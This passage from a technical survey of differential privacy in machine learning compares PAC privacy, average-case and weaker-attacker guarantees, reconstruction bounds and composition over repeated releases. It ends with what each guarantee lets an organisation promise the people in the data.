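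### Dependence on the sampling distribution

Drawing random halves of a real pool protects unusual people better than most average-case definitions do. For example, a wealth survey might have a pool of 200 people, one of whom has $100 billion, and publish the average of a random 100. That person is in about half of the simulated samples, so the average has a standard deviation of about $0.5 billion. A budget of 0.02 nats then requires noise of $2.5 billion, which hides the billionaire but makes the average useless. An attack that uses a query built from one person's features fails for a similar reason, because the simulation runs after the attacker has chosen the query. If the trainer instead simulated new people from a population with very few billionaires, the samples would usually include none, as in Bayesian DP, and the noise would be far too small.

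But the guarantee protects only the choice of the random half. PAC privacy assumes that the attacker knows the pool, so it gives no protection when being in the pool is itself sensitive, as with a hospital whose patients all have one disease. Xiao and Devadas acknowledge that the method does not apply when the trainer cannot simulate the data. Random sampling avoids this problem but leaves half of the records unused.

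Choosing from only 128 subsets creates a weakness that fully random sampling and standard DP do not have. Each known member or non-member rules out about half of the subsets. An attacker who knows how the trainer assigned records to subsets, and learns from another source whether each of about ten people was included, can usually identify the real subset and therefore everyone else's membership. The formula does not rule this out, because this attacker's success rate is close to 100% even before seeing any answer. The trainer can reduce the risk by keeping the assignment secret.

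The simulation also takes a lot of computation. Zhu and colleagues trained 128 image classifiers with 36.5 million weights each, and every query runs through all of them. Running them in parallel keeps the delay short, but the computation is still about 128 times that of one model. For a model like VaultGemma, the same design would take 128 pre-training runs. The text system avoids this by training only adapters, so it protects the fine-tuning text but not the public model's training data.

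### Comparisons with differential privacy

Xiao and Devadas report that the average of the CIFAR-10 images needs noise of length 0.28 under PAC privacy and 17.7 under a worst-case analysis, 63 times as much. But these amounts of noise protect an individual to very different degrees. The first comes with a budget of 1 nat, which sets no limit on the success of an attacker who starts with a 50% chance of guessing membership, while the second corresponds to ε of about 0.03 at δ = 10⁻⁵. If both methods must limit the success of membership inference to 73%, as DP does at ε = 1, the standard formulas give noise of about 0.84 for PAC privacy and 0.50 for DP. PAC privacy needs more because its noise has to cover the variation that all the images cause together, while DP noise has to hide only one image. PAC privacy can therefore need more noise than DP for simple statistics with a known sensitivity.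 Its advantage is greatest for complex algorithms with stable outputs, where the only known bounds on sensitivity are very loose.

Zhu and colleagues match the PAC and DP guarantees by how far each limits the success rate of membership inference from a 50% prior, and describe a limit of 51.08% as equivalent to ε = 0.04 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The two are equivalent only on this measure. Because mutual information is an average, the PAC privacy budget of 0.00023 nats would also permit an algorithm that reveals a person's membership outright about once in 3,000 runs, while the DP guarantee would allow this at most once in 100,000.

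Zhu and colleagues compare their method with a DP prediction service that trains models on separate parts of the data and releases a noisy majority vote. In their experiments, the DP service's accuracy falls to that of random guessing as the number of queries grows. DP accounting can assign a smaller privacy loss to a vote when the models agree, but they left this out because the resulting ε depends on the data, whereas their own guarantee is fixed in advance. The comparison is fair for a service whose guarantee must be set beforehand, but it gives DP no benefit from the agreement between models that PAC privacy relies on.

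The paper also compares its 87.79% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 72.32% for the best DP-SGD model at ε = 1 without public images. It notes that the DP-SGD model is public and can answer unlimited queries, while its own model stays behind an interface with a finite query budget. The paper's released model allows a closer comparison with DP training, since both then use public ImageNet images and publish a model. The released model reached 91.86%, compared with 94.7% for DP training at ε = 1. It limits membership inference much more strictly but does not protect membership of the pool.

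## Standard differential privacy measured against weaker attackers

PAC privacy and the average-case definitions replace the standard guarantee. A more cautious approach keeps the usual noise and the usual ε, and adds a second, tighter limit for attackers who know less. The standard proof gives the attacker some knowledge only to simplify the argument. Ertan and van Dijk, for example, let their attacker see the sum of all the other clipped gradients at every step, though they note that real attackers don't have such knowledge.

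### An attacker who does not have the record

In *Optimal privacy guarantees for a relaxed threat model*, Kaissis, Ziller and colleagues (2023) have in mind a hospital that shares a model but never releases its data. Their attacker knows the training method and every record except the target's, and tries to tell whether the trainer added anything to the known records.

An attacker who has the target record can calculate which way it would push the model and look for movement in that direction. Without the record, the attacker can only measure how far the output is from where the known records alone would have put it. Noise also moves the output in every direction, so the record's effect is harder to detect this way. Kaissis and colleagues prove that no single test is best for every possible record, and they derive exact error rates for a test based on the size of the movement.

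Suppose the record shifts the output by one standard deviation of the noise, and the attacker accepts a false positive rate of 5%. An attacker who has the record detects its presence 26% of the time. For an attacker without the record, the formulas give a detection rate of 17% if the output is a single number and 7% if it is a list of 30 numbers.

Kaissis and colleagues then reduced the noise in DP-SGD until the weaker attacker had the error rates that a standard attacker has at ε = 1. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 67% to 81%. On ImageNet, the same adjustment at ε = 10 raised accuracy only from 46% to 48%.

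The tighter limit does not cover the usual membership inference attack, in which the attacker starts with a copy of the target record. Kaissis and colleagues equate their attacker with one who runs "offline" attacks, which save computation by never training comparison models on the target record. But an attacker who has the record can train comparison models on it, and the limit then no longer applies.

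### An attacker who does not know the other records

*Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (Lowy, Li and colleagues, 2024) makes the opposite assumption, that the attacker has the target's record but does not know which other records the trainer used. As in the membership game for PAC privacy, the attacker knows a pool of 2n records from which the trainer drew n at random.

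This uncertainty matters most when the pool contains outliers. Suppose it has two, and the output shows that at least one of them was in the data. An attacker who knows that the second was absent can conclude that the first was present. An attacker who doesn't know this can't be sure, because the second outlier could also explain the output.

Lowy and colleagues define practical membership privacy (PMP) by averaging over the possible choices of the other records. Its parameter limits how much the target's presence can change the probability of any output after this averaging. They prove that every ε-DP algorithm satisfies PMP with a parameter no larger than ε, and often much smaller. The PMP parameter limits the success of an attacker who doesn't know which other records were chosen, just as an ε of the same size limits the standard attacker's success.

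Their most striking result concerns the exponential mechanism, which scores each option against the data and picks one at random, favouring good scores. The task was to choose the most central of 32 points for six records drawn from a pool of 12 that included two extreme outliers. Under standard differential privacy, ε was 10, which allows an attack to succeed more than 99.99% of the time, but the PMP parameter was only 0.123, which limits success to 53%.

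Most of this reduction comes from a formula that overestimates ε, not from the attacker's uncertainty. The formula gives an ε of 10 because it is based on the largest change that one record can make to any option's score. In this experiment, all the options lie at distance 1 from the origin and the outliers at distance 50, so an outlier changes every score by nearly the same amount and has almost no effect on the choice. Calculating the probabilities directly gives a true ε of at most about 0.4, so even an attacker who knew all the other records would be right at most 60% of the time.

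The experiments with Gaussian noise use an exact formula for ε and 100 records instead of six. In one of them, a standard ε of 5 corresponded to a PMP parameter of about 1. But these experiments use a δ of 0.01, which equals 1/n and is far too large for a meaningful guarantee. For averages, the bound also reduces to comparing the target with each record that might have taken its place, so it does not use the attacker's uncertainty about the other records.

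Lowy and colleagues therefore give a plausible reason why attacks fail at large ε, but their numbers are weak evidence of how much the attacker's uncertainty protects privacy in real training. They also show that PMP is not enough by itself, because with six records an algorithm can have a PMP parameter below 0.08 without satisfying pure DP for any finite ε.

### Secrets that are easy to guess

*A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues, 2025) lets the attacker know and even choose all the records except those of the targets, but varies what the attacker wants to find out and how easy that is to guess. The paper first appeared in July 2025 as *Beyond the Worst Case*.

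Suppose that a guess about a target would be right with probability p if the attacker had not seen the model. Under pure DP, seeing the model can raise this probability to at most

e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/p).

The formula also covers partial reconstruction, because a guess can count as right if it is close enough. For an attack on many people, the number of successes is limited to what independent coin tosses with these probabilities would give. This limit requires the targets' secrets to be independent of one another.

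Swanberg and colleagues apply their bounds to three kinds of secret in a language model's training text. They measure the attacker's advantage, which is the increase in the success rate divided by the largest possible increase. The table shows the ε needed to keep this advantage below 0.05 for the most easily guessed secret of each kind, at δ = 10⁻⁵. The second and third priors are those implied by the published ε.

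| Secret | Chance of guessing it beforehand | ε needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nine random digits | 1 in a billion | 17.8 |
| A name in an email, given the surrounding text | about 0.5% | 2.37 |
| A nine-digit password that a person chose | about 18% | 0.25 |

At ε = 1, the advantage for the most common password can reach 0.24, which means the attacker's success rate rises from about 18% to at most 38%. For a password of median popularity, the limit on the advantage is far below 0.05. People in the same dataset, with the same ε, can therefore face very different absolute risks. Many studies of memorisation plant random digits in the training data, and such tests can greatly understate the risk to people with predictable secrets.

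The priors are estimates. Swanberg and colleagues assumed a standard curve for password popularity and used GPT-2 to estimate how predictable the names were. They acknowledge that a real attacker would also have only an approximate prior.

They compared the limits with attacks on a privately fine-tuned GPT-2, in which each planted secret was one of ten tokens. When the secrets were equally likely, the limit almost matched the success of the best possible attack on an idealised version of the training noise. When some secrets were more likely than others, the two were further apart, so the limit may be too pessimistic in that case. At ε = 10, the attack on the real model did much worse than the idealised one, possibly because it used only the final model.

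### Why reconstruction is harder than detection

A membership inference attacker only has to decide whether a record was in the training data, while a reconstruction attacker has to identify the record from a vast number of possibilities. In some settings only reconstruction does harm. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle, 2023) gives the example of a social network, where everyone can see who has an account but the photos and messages are private.

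Hayes and colleagues tried to reconstruct training images using every noisy gradient and all the other records. The attack began to work well only at an ε between 100 and 1,000 on MNIST, and between 1,000 and 10,000 on CIFAR-10. Those thresholds come from one attack that had almost no prior knowledge of the target image, so they are weak evidence about an attacker who has a shortlist of candidates.

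*Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on the success of any attack, even by someone who knows all the other records. If the trainer leaves out the target's record, the model contains no information about it, so the attacker guesses correctly with probability at most p, the chance of success of the best guess made without the model. This probability acts as the false positive rate of a membership test. Including the record can raise the attacker's chance of success to at most the highest true positive rate that the privacy guarantee allows at a false positive rate of p.

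The limit is easy to calculate for DP-SGD when every step uses the whole dataset. With 100 steps and a noise multiplier of 5, the record can shift the accumulated result by √100/5 = 2 standard deviations of the noise, which corresponds to an ε of about 10 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The attacker's success is then at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + 2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Chance of guessing the secret beforehand | Limit from the whole error curve | Limit from ε = 10 and δ alone |
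|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 10% | 76% | 99.96% |
| 1% | 37% | 99.6% |
| 1 in a million | 0.3% | 2.2% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.003% | 0.003% |

The same training run protects nine random digits very well but barely protects a yes-or-no medical field. Reconstruction is therefore hard only while most of the record is unknown. An attacker who is missing just one field has an easier task, much closer to the top of the table than to the bottom.

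When DP-SGD samples its batches, the error curve has no such simple formula, but privacy accountants can compute it numerically. Swanberg and colleagues report tighter limits than Kulynych and colleagues for Gaussian noise. With a shift of 2 and a 10% prior, their method gives about 61% instead of 76%. But they define neighbouring datasets by replacing a record, which can shift DP-SGD's result twice as far as adding one. Their limit for the training run in the table is therefore about 94%, which is looser than that of Kulynych and colleagues.

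Hayes and colleagues also found that DP-SGD runs with the same ε and δ but different settings can differ considerably in how often reconstruction succeeds. A trainer who cares about reconstruction therefore needs the whole error curve or a calculation for the settings used.

### Less noise, or a better description of the noise

A new analysis cannot make an existing model more private. *That which we call private* (Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues, 2019) makes this point about tighter accounting. A trainer can still use a better analysis to choose the noise for the next model, but whether that is safe depends on where the improvement comes from.

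Kulynych and colleagues trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews while limiting the rise in any attack's success to 15 percentage points. With their bound, meeting this limit took about 20% less noise than with an earlier bound based on Rényi divergence, and accuracy rose from 52% to 70%. The saving is legitimate because both bounds assume the same strong attacker and the earlier one was loose.

The saving that Kaissis and colleagues report depends on the attacker not having the record. Their example with 30 numbers shows the danger. Suppose the trainer cuts the noise to 35% of its original level, so that an attacker without the record does as well as the standard attacker did before. At a false positive rate of 5%, the detection rates are:

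| Attacker | Original noise | Noise cut to 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Does not have the record | 7% | 26% |
| Has the record | 26% | 89% |

If the attacker later obtains the record, detection rises to 26% with the original noise and to 89% with the reduced noise. Kaissis and colleagues prove that extra knowledge can weaken the tighter limit, but never beyond the standard guarantee for the noise actually used. A trainer who keeps the original noise therefore risks losing only the tighter limit, while one who reduces the noise cannot restore the original protection once the model is public.

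A limit that depends on a prior can also weaken even if the trainer releases nothing new. In the DP-SGD example, an attacker who doesn't know a nine-digit number has at most a 0.003% chance of recovering it. If a leak elsewhere reveals the first eight digits, the chance of guessing the number without using the model rises to 10%, and the limit on recovering it rises to 76%. Kulynych and colleagues warn that an organisation could choose an unrealistically low prior to make a release look safe.

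Lowy and colleagues say they do not offer PMP as a substitute for DP, because later releases can reduce an attacker's uncertainty. Yet they also suggest that practitioners use it to choose ε, and that a larger ε is acceptable when the records are similar. This advice is hard to reconcile with their warning, since the chosen noise must still protect people after the uncertainty is gone. Swanberg and colleagues also offer their bounds for setting ε, but warn against treating them as a general reason to weaken safeguards.

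It is safer to report both the worst-case figure and the one for the weaker attacker. *Generalised Likelihood Ratio Testing Adversaries through the Differential Privacy Lens* (2022), which studies an attacker much like the one without the record, recommends reporting its guarantees alongside the worst-case ones. Kaissis and colleagues propose a privacy certificate that lists the risk under both sets of assumptions.

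### Whether choosing ε is the real difficulty

Cyffers argues that people put too much blame on the choice of ε. Estimating a privacy risk in context is hard under any method, and DP only makes the difficulty visible. Researchers still use accuracy as a measure, even though few people could say what accuracy a classifier needs for a given task.

Cyffers also objects to lowering ε by trusting more parties. In federated learning, a given amount of noise might give each of 10,000 participants an ε of 10 against a server they do not trust. If they trust the server and count only what it publishes, the same noise gives an ε of about 0.1. The scope of a guarantee can matter as much as its size. Apple's first deployment advertised an ε of 1 but allowed a total of 16 per person per day.

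On this view, a large ε that remains after careful accounting is useful information, because it means either that private training is not yet good enough for the task or that the task consists of learning exactly what people want to hide. In the first case, Cyffers accepts that a trainer may still use DP with a large ε, as long as the trainer does not claim a full privacy guarantee.

*Attaxonomy* (2024), which classifies attacks by their goals and the attacker's knowledge, argues that the attacker assumed in standard differential privacy is often far too strong to help in setting ε for a real deployment. *What to Consider When Considering Differential Privacy for Policy* (2024) calls worst-case reasoning natural when the consequences would be immense, but says planning for the most likely outcome is often preferable.

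Planning for a likely attacker requires deciding who that is. *Algorithms with More Granular Differential Privacy Guarantees* lists strangers, close friends, relatives, companies and governments, all with different knowledge and resources. *Differential Privacy* (2014), which proposes an economic method for choosing ε, says a key benefit of DP is that nobody has to guess what the attacker knows. *Stolen Memories* (2019) tested an attack on models trained at various values of ε and concluded that the practical benefits of a large ε "cannot be taken for granted".

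The DP-SGD example supports Cyffers's point that context matters, since ε = 10 can mean a 0.003% risk or a 98% risk depending on the secret. But Cyffers also recommends translating every guarantee into ε and δ for publication, and does not consider some looseness in the translation a serious problem. For a secret with a 1% prior, that translation raises the limit from 37% to 99.6%. Publishing the whole error curve, or at least the noise level and number of steps, would avoid this increase without assuming a weaker attacker.

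## How guarantees add up over many releases

The ε that a trainer reports for a model already includes the privacy losses from thousands of training steps. If the trainer later retrains the model, or another organisation publishes something about the same people, the total loss grows. The alternatives to standard DP vary widely in how well they account for this accumulation.

### Ten thousand small losses

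Suppose training takes 10,000 steps and each step satisfies pure DP with ε = 0.01. Simple addition gives a total ε of 100, which guarantees nothing in practice. Strong composition gives about 5.3 if the trainer accepts a δ of 10⁻⁵.

The privacy loss at each step lies between −0.01 and 0.01, and its average is at most ε²/2, or 0.00005. Over 10,000 steps, the total averages at most 0.5. Each step uses fresh noise, so the losses partly cancel, and the total has a standard deviation of about 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. A total of 5.3 is 4.8 standard deviations above the average, and the probability of exceeding it is small enough to fall within δ. Lecture slides from OpenDP, an open-source privacy project, give the rule in terms of zCDP: each step has a ρ of ε²/2, these add up to a total ρ, and the final ε is that total plus 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)), with the total ρ used there too.

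| Steps at ε = 0.01 | Simple addition | Strong composition, δ = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.48 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 5.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 98 |

Simple addition gives the smaller total for fewer than about two dozen steps. Strong composition also becomes less effective in very long runs, because the average loss grows in proportion to the number of steps and eventually exceeds the random variation. At a million steps, the average loss accounts for 50 of the total of 98.

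The formula slightly overstates the worst-case privacy loss. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2015) gives the exact limit on how far privacy can degrade over repeated use, which is about 4.4 for 10,000 steps.

Pure DP cannot benefit from any of this. *Composition Basics*, a post on DifferentialPrivacy.org, gives an example in which simple addition is exact. Someone publishes many counts with Laplace noise, and one person's record raises every count by one. If all the noisy counts are above the true ones, every step has its maximum loss. With 10,000 counts, the probability of this is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, but pure DP's bound must hold for every outcome, so the total is still 100. To keep the total at 5.3 by simple addition, a trainer would have to reduce ε to 0.00053 per step, which takes about 19 times as much noise.

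### Uncertainty that cancels out

A company with 100 employees publishes their exact average salary, which is 60,000. After one more person joins, it publishes the new average, which is 60,400.

Neither figure alone reveals the newcomer's pay. The first excludes it, and the second combines it with 100 other salaries. An attacker who knows each of those salaries only to within about 10,000 is uncertain about their total by about 100,000. A definition that relies on the attacker's uncertainty, such as noiseless or distributional DP, can therefore permit either release on its own without added noise. But the two figures together give the newcomer's exact pay, 101 × 60,400 − 100 × 60,000 = 100,400.

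The colleagues' salaries act as noise in the second release, but the first release contains the same noise, so subtraction removes it. Standard DP adds fresh noise to each release, which subtraction does not remove. If the company caps salaries at 200,000 and uses ε = 1 for each average, each published figure is off by about 2,800, and the attacker's estimate of the newcomer's pay is off by about 400,000.

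In *Why Privacy Needs Composition*, Steinke and Ullman (2020) describe the same attack on health insurance data. An employer learns that 416 employees have filed claims for a certain condition. The next day, after a new employee signs up, the number is 417, so the employer concludes that the new employee has the condition.

More elaborate definitions have the same problem. In Pufferfish privacy, the designer lists the secrets to protect and the beliefs an attacker might hold, and the release may change the attacker's odds between two secrets by a factor of at most e^ε. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) constructs algorithms that leak nothing by this standard when run once but reveal the whole dataset when run a few times.

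One of their examples needs as few as three secret bits, which the attacker regards as independent coin tosses. Half the time, the algorithm reports whether the second bit differs from the first and whether the third differs from the first. Otherwise it reports whether the number of ones is odd. Neither report alone changes the probability that any particular bit is 1. Suppose the bits are 1, 0, 1. The first report shows that the second bit differs from the first and the third does not, so the bits are either 1, 0, 1 or 0, 1, 0. The second report shows that the number of ones is even, which leaves only 1, 0, 1. On average, an attacker needs three runs to see both reports.

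Adding more secrets or possible attackers to a Pufferfish definition does not generally help its guarantees add up. Bai and colleagues prove that Pufferfish losses can add up linearly only if the algorithms also satisfy certain extra inequalities. If the guarantee must also survive later processing of the output, each of those inequalities has to take the same form as in DP. They therefore start from DP algorithms and calculate what Pufferfish guarantee these provide. The theorem covers Pufferfish without a δ, and they only conjecture that the same holds with one.

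### Questions that depend on earlier answers

In the salary example, the company could have planned both releases in advance. Training is harder because each step depends on the results of earlier ones. Standard DP allows for this because its inequality holds for every dataset, whatever an attacker has learned from earlier steps. An average-case guarantee requires the data to look random to the attacker, and the data no longer look random after one release.

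Steinke and Ullman show how badly this can go wrong. Each of n people has a secret value of +1 or −1, drawn at random. One algorithm takes a list of n guesses from the user and publishes the entire dataset if the guesses correlate with it strongly enough. Suppose there are 10,000 people and the required correlation is 0.05. Random guesses typically have a correlation of 0.01, so they succeed about three times in ten million. The algorithm therefore satisfies an average-case definition that ignores very unlikely failures.

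The other algorithm is randomised response, which publishes each person's true value with probability 55% and the opposite value otherwise. It satisfies standard DP with ε of about 0.2. Its output has a correlation of about 0.1 with the data, so a user who submits that output as the list of guesses almost always receives the whole dataset.

Steinke and Ullman use the first algorithm, which no one would build on purpose, to represent any algorithm that behaves well on most inputs and fails completely on a few. An average-case analysis gives little weight to those few inputs because they are improbable, but an earlier release can make them likely.

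### Four axioms

These examples leave open whether some other definition could relax the worst case and still compose well. Blanc, Pires and Pitassi (2025), in *Differential privacy from axioms*, prove that, in one sense, none can. They consider any rule that gives each algorithm a single number, with lower numbers meaning more privacy, and call an algorithm private if its number is at most 1. They require four things of the rule:

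1. **Preprocessing.** Reordering the records, or relabelling their values, before running an algorithm does not raise its number. Relabelling may also merge several values into one.
2. **No blatant non-privacy.** A private algorithm never lets an attacker recover 90% of the records on average. This applies to data so varied that the attacker could not have guessed even one record beforehand.
3. **Strong composition.** If ℓ algorithms each have the number ε, running all of them has a number of roughly ε · ℓ^c, for some c below 1.
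4. **Linear scalability.** With k times as much data, some algorithm can do the same job with a number about k times smaller, provided k is large enough.

The third axiom is weaker than what DP provides, because it covers only algorithms that the analyst fixes in advance. The fourth gives the numbers a meaning. Without it, anyone could take a rule whose numbers add up linearly, replace each number with its square root, and claim strong composition. Together, the two axioms imply that analysts can reuse data efficiently. If c is ½, running 100 analyses on one dataset takes roughly 10 times as much data as running one, compared with 100 times as much if each analysis had its own data.

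The theorem concerns statistical tasks, in which an algorithm receives independent samples from an unknown distribution and has to give a correct answer about that distribution. If an algorithm uses n records and is private under a rule that meets all four axioms, then for any ε and δ there is an (ε, δ)-DP algorithm that solves the same tasks with a failure probability at most a constant factor higher. The number of records the DP algorithm needs is polynomial in n, 1/ε and log(1/δ), and is roughly n² when c is ½ and the records can take many different values.

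### From the axioms to differential privacy

The proof uses a property called stability. An algorithm is stable if it gives nearly the same distribution of outputs on two independent samples from the same source. Blanc and colleagues show that an unstable algorithm must have a fairly high privacy number, because an attacker can use copies of it to reconstruct the data:

1. Take an unstable algorithm and a dataset of m records. Make many copies of the algorithm, each of which first relabels the possible values in its own random way.
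2. Each copy's output gives a little evidence about which records are present. To see why, turn the dataset into a completely different one by replacing a tenth of the records at a time. Instability means that the outputs at the two ends differ noticeably, so the ten replacements together must account for the difference. Random relabelling makes all ten replacements statistically alike, so each accounts for at least a tenth of it on average.
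3. Collect enough of this evidence to single out the dataset. The number of copies needed grows with the logarithm of the number of possible datasets, which comes to about m log m. For 1,000 records with a million possible values, there are about e^7,900 datasets, so the attack takes thousands of copies, times a constant that depends on how unstable the algorithm is.
4. Choose the dataset that best fits all the outputs. It contains more than 90% of the true records.

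The second axiom implies that the copies together are not private. The third then implies that at least one copy has a number above roughly 1/m^c. Relabelling cannot raise the number, so the original algorithm's number is at least as high. Therefore, any algorithm with a number below about 1/m^c must be stable.

A private algorithm's number may be as high as 1, so the proof first has to lower it. By the fourth axiom, using k times as much data lowers it to about 1/k. The dataset then has m = kn records, so k has to exceed (kn)^c. For c = ½, k must exceed n, so m must exceed n². With linear composition, c would be 1 and k would have to exceed kn, which is impossible.

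The last step turns the stable algorithm into a DP one, using a method adapted from a 2023 paper by Bun, Gaboardi and colleagues. It runs a version of the stable algorithm on many separate batches of data with the same random numbers each time, so that most batches often give the same answer. A DP selection rule then publishes an answer that appears often enough. One person's record can change the answer of only one batch, so a little noise is enough to hide that change.

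### Publishing half the dataset

Blanc and colleagues also show that the theorem fails if any of the axioms is missing. For each one, they construct a rule that meets the others and calls an obviously unacceptable algorithm private:

| Missing requirement | What then counts as private |
|---|---|
| Reordering | Publishing the first half of the dataset |
| Relabelling | Publishing everything whenever one value makes up at least 60% of the records |
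| No blatant non-privacy | Any algorithm at all |
| Strong composition, with linear composition in its place | Publishing any fixed half of the dataset |
| Linear scalability | Publishing any fixed half of the dataset |

The fourth row matters most for the alternatives to DP. Its rule assigns 2k/n to an algorithm that uses k of the n records, so an algorithm that publishes half of the records gets exactly 1. Reordering and relabelling do not change k. An attacker who sees half of the records cannot recover 90% of all the records. With more data, the same k records are a smaller share, so the number falls, as the fourth axiom requires. Two algorithms that each use k records use at most 2k in total, so the numbers add up linearly.

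Naming any one value that can occur in the data is very hard under DP, but this rule permits it. Publishing the first record solves the task. Blanc and colleagues prove that for a trillion possible values, a DP algorithm with ε = 1 and a suitably small δ needs more than 10,000 records to succeed even half the time.

Requiring linear composition therefore does not exclude bad definitions, but a definition that composes only linearly is not necessarily bad. Pure DP, for example, composes only linearly and is stricter than (ε, δ)-DP.

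### How far the theorem reaches

For someone training a model on a fixed dataset, Blanc and colleagues' theorem supports a much weaker claim than their conclusion that "we may as well use the worst-case definition".

The extra data may not exist. A hospital with 10,000 patients would need on the order of 100 million, before allowing for ε and δ. VaultGemma's training data has 13 billion sequences, and no one could collect the square of that number. The n² figure is also the favourable case. The formal theorem covers small sets of possible values as well, and its bound grows at least as fast as n⁶. These are upper limits, so a particular task may need far less. But trainers who consider an average-case definition usually hope to cut the noise by some factor on the data they already have, and the theorem does not rule out savings of that size.

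The conversion may also take too much computation. The fourth axiom requires only that a suitable algorithm exists for the larger dataset, not that it runs in a reasonable time. Blanc and colleagues do not know whether an efficient version of their result is possible. Even their proof that DP meets the fourth axiom relies on an inefficient procedure.

Unlike training a classifier to work on new patients, publishing a company's payroll total or a town's exact population is not a statistical task, because the answer concerns those particular people. The theorem also assumes independent records, so, as Bai and colleagues point out, it does not apply to correlated data such as infections within a family.

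The theorem shows that a different algorithm, with more data, can solve the same tasks under DP. It does not make the original algorithm safer, so a model already trained under an average-case guarantee may still expose an outlier.

The theorem rules out any definition that meets all four axioms and makes possible statistical tasks that are impossible under DP with any polynomial amount of data. An alternative definition must therefore give up one of the axioms or offer a more limited reduction in the data needed.

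### Which alternatives fail which axiom

Blanc and colleagues list random DP and on-average KL privacy among the average-case definitions that compose only linearly. The other entries in this table follow from the definitions and the examples above.

| Guarantee | How it adds up | Axiom it fails |
|---|---|---|
| (ε, δ)-DP | Roughly with the square root of the number of releases while each ε is small | None |
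| Pure DP | In proportion to the number of releases | Strong composition |
| Final-model DP | Like DP, counting every model released | None |
| Random DP, on-average KL privacy | In proportion to the number of releases | Strong composition |
| Noiseless and distributional DP | Can fail at the second release | Strong composition; relabelling |
| Per-instance privacy | Simply, if the record's losses are fixed in advance | Relabelling |
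| Bayesian DP | Over a number of steps fixed in advance | Relabelling |
| PAC privacy | Budgets add for planned releases; other releases need extra tracking | Relabelling |

Relabelling can break any guarantee tied to one dataset or one distribution. It can turn a typical record into an outlier, for example by changing every salary except one to zero. The exact total then reveals that salary, even though the algorithm hasn't changed. Bai and colleagues note that definitions based on an attacker's beliefs almost always fail this axiom.

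It is debatable whether that counts against them. Blanc and colleagues defend the axiom by arguing that leaking one person's record is as bad as leaking another's. An average-case definition is designed to treat rare values differently, so its supporters have no reason to accept the axiom.

Per-instance privacy does not fit the framework well, because it gives a separate number for every record and dataset. When a record's losses depend on earlier noise, adding them up requires either a filter that enforces a budget or Thudi and colleagues' theorem on expected losses. Bayesian DP is limited in a more practical way, because its accounting uses the total number of steps to calculate each step's privacy loss. A trainer who continues training later therefore has to recalculate the earlier losses.

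To get a valid limit on a weaker attacker's success over many releases, the trainer can combine the releases' standard DP guarantees first and then calculate the attacker's chance of success from the total. This works if the limit assumes only how hard a secret is to guess, as long as the assumed starting chance of guessing it is still right. It doesn't work if the limit assumes that the attacker doesn't know the other records, because the first release may have revealed something about them.

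### Whether one release needs strong composition

DP-SGD needs strong composition even if the trainer publishes only one model, because its proof must account for the privacy loss at every step. A method that treats all of training as a single operation, as PAC privacy does, needs composition only if there is more than one release.

Suppose a hospital publishes a new model every month for three years, each with ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁵, and a patient's record is in all 36 training sets. Simple addition gives a total ε of 36. If the hospital has recorded the zCDP budget of each run, which is about 0.02 for Gaussian noise at this ε, the budgets add up to 0.75 and the total ε is about 6.6. If the hospital knows only that each run satisfies pure DP with ε = 1, the strong composition formula gives 47, which is worse than simple addition. A trainer who expects to retrain should therefore keep the full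 accounting, not just the published ε.

Fine-tuning adds privacy loss only for people whose data it uses. If a company publishes a differentially private model and then fine-tunes it on other people's records, the people in the original data lose no further privacy, because for them the fine-tuning is post-processing of a private output. Anyone in both datasets incurs both losses. If the company fine-tunes on the original data, it has to count the two releases separately, because a final-model guarantee can't cover both stages as one run when the first model is already public.

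A trainer who publishes one model and deletes the data still can't control what other organisations release. *Lecture 5* (Smith, 2023) gives the example of two hospitals that share some patients and each run their own private analysis. Under standard DP, the total ε for a patient of both is at most the sum of the two hospitals' ε values. This holds even if neither hospital knows about the other.

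Simple addition is enough for a patient who appears in only a few such releases, so strong composition is not essential. The total must still hold if the second hospital designs its analysis after reading the first one's results, and both pure DP and (ε, δ)-DP guarantee this. An average-case guarantee from the second hospital does not ensure that the total holds, because the first hospital's results may have changed what an attacker knows about the shared patients.

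## What the alternative guarantees tell the people in the data

A hospital that wants to train a model on patients' records has to tell the patients what protection they will get. With standard DP, it can do this before anyone enrolls, because the guarantee holds whatever the other records are.

The promise compares the results with and without the patient's record, so it does not cover what a study reveals about people in general. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) defends this choice by arguing that a definition that compared beliefs before and after the release would count every general finding, such as the link between smoking and cancer, as a privacy violation.

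The comparison also fits a patient's decision about whether to take part. *Differential Privacy*, the 2014 paper on choosing ε by economic reasoning, finds that a private study can sometimes be more accurate than a non-private one at the same cost. People who face less risk accept less payment, so the analyst can recruit more of them. A guarantee can only help recruitment in this way if it exists when people decide.

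The other guarantees support different statements, most of which come with a condition:

| Guarantee | What an organisation can tell a person | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DP | "Whoever else takes part, your record changes the odds of any result by at most this much." | The code adds the stated noise |
| Final-model DP | "The same holds for anyone who sees only the finished model." | Checkpoints stay secret, and the loss function meets the proof's conditions |
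| Per-instance privacy | "In this dataset, your record made at most this much difference." | The other records stay as they are |
| Average-case privacy | "If your data are typical, your record makes little difference." | The assumed distribution is right, and the attacker knows no more than assumed |
| PAC privacy | "Nobody can tell with more than 52% accuracy whether our random draw picked you." | Being in the pool is not itself a secret |
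| DP against a weaker attacker | "Someone with a 1% chance of guessing your secret now will have at most a 37% chance afterwards." | The attacker's starting chance really is 1% |
| Privacy audit | "The attacks we tried recovered this much." | Nobody finds a better attack |

The condition can be reasonable. Desfontaines and colleagues list censuses, phone polls and elections as cases where an attacker is unlikely to control many records. But the person has to rely on the organisation's judgement that the condition holds. For per-instance privacy, the organisation also cannot state the number until it has the data.

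### Why a personal ε is sensitive

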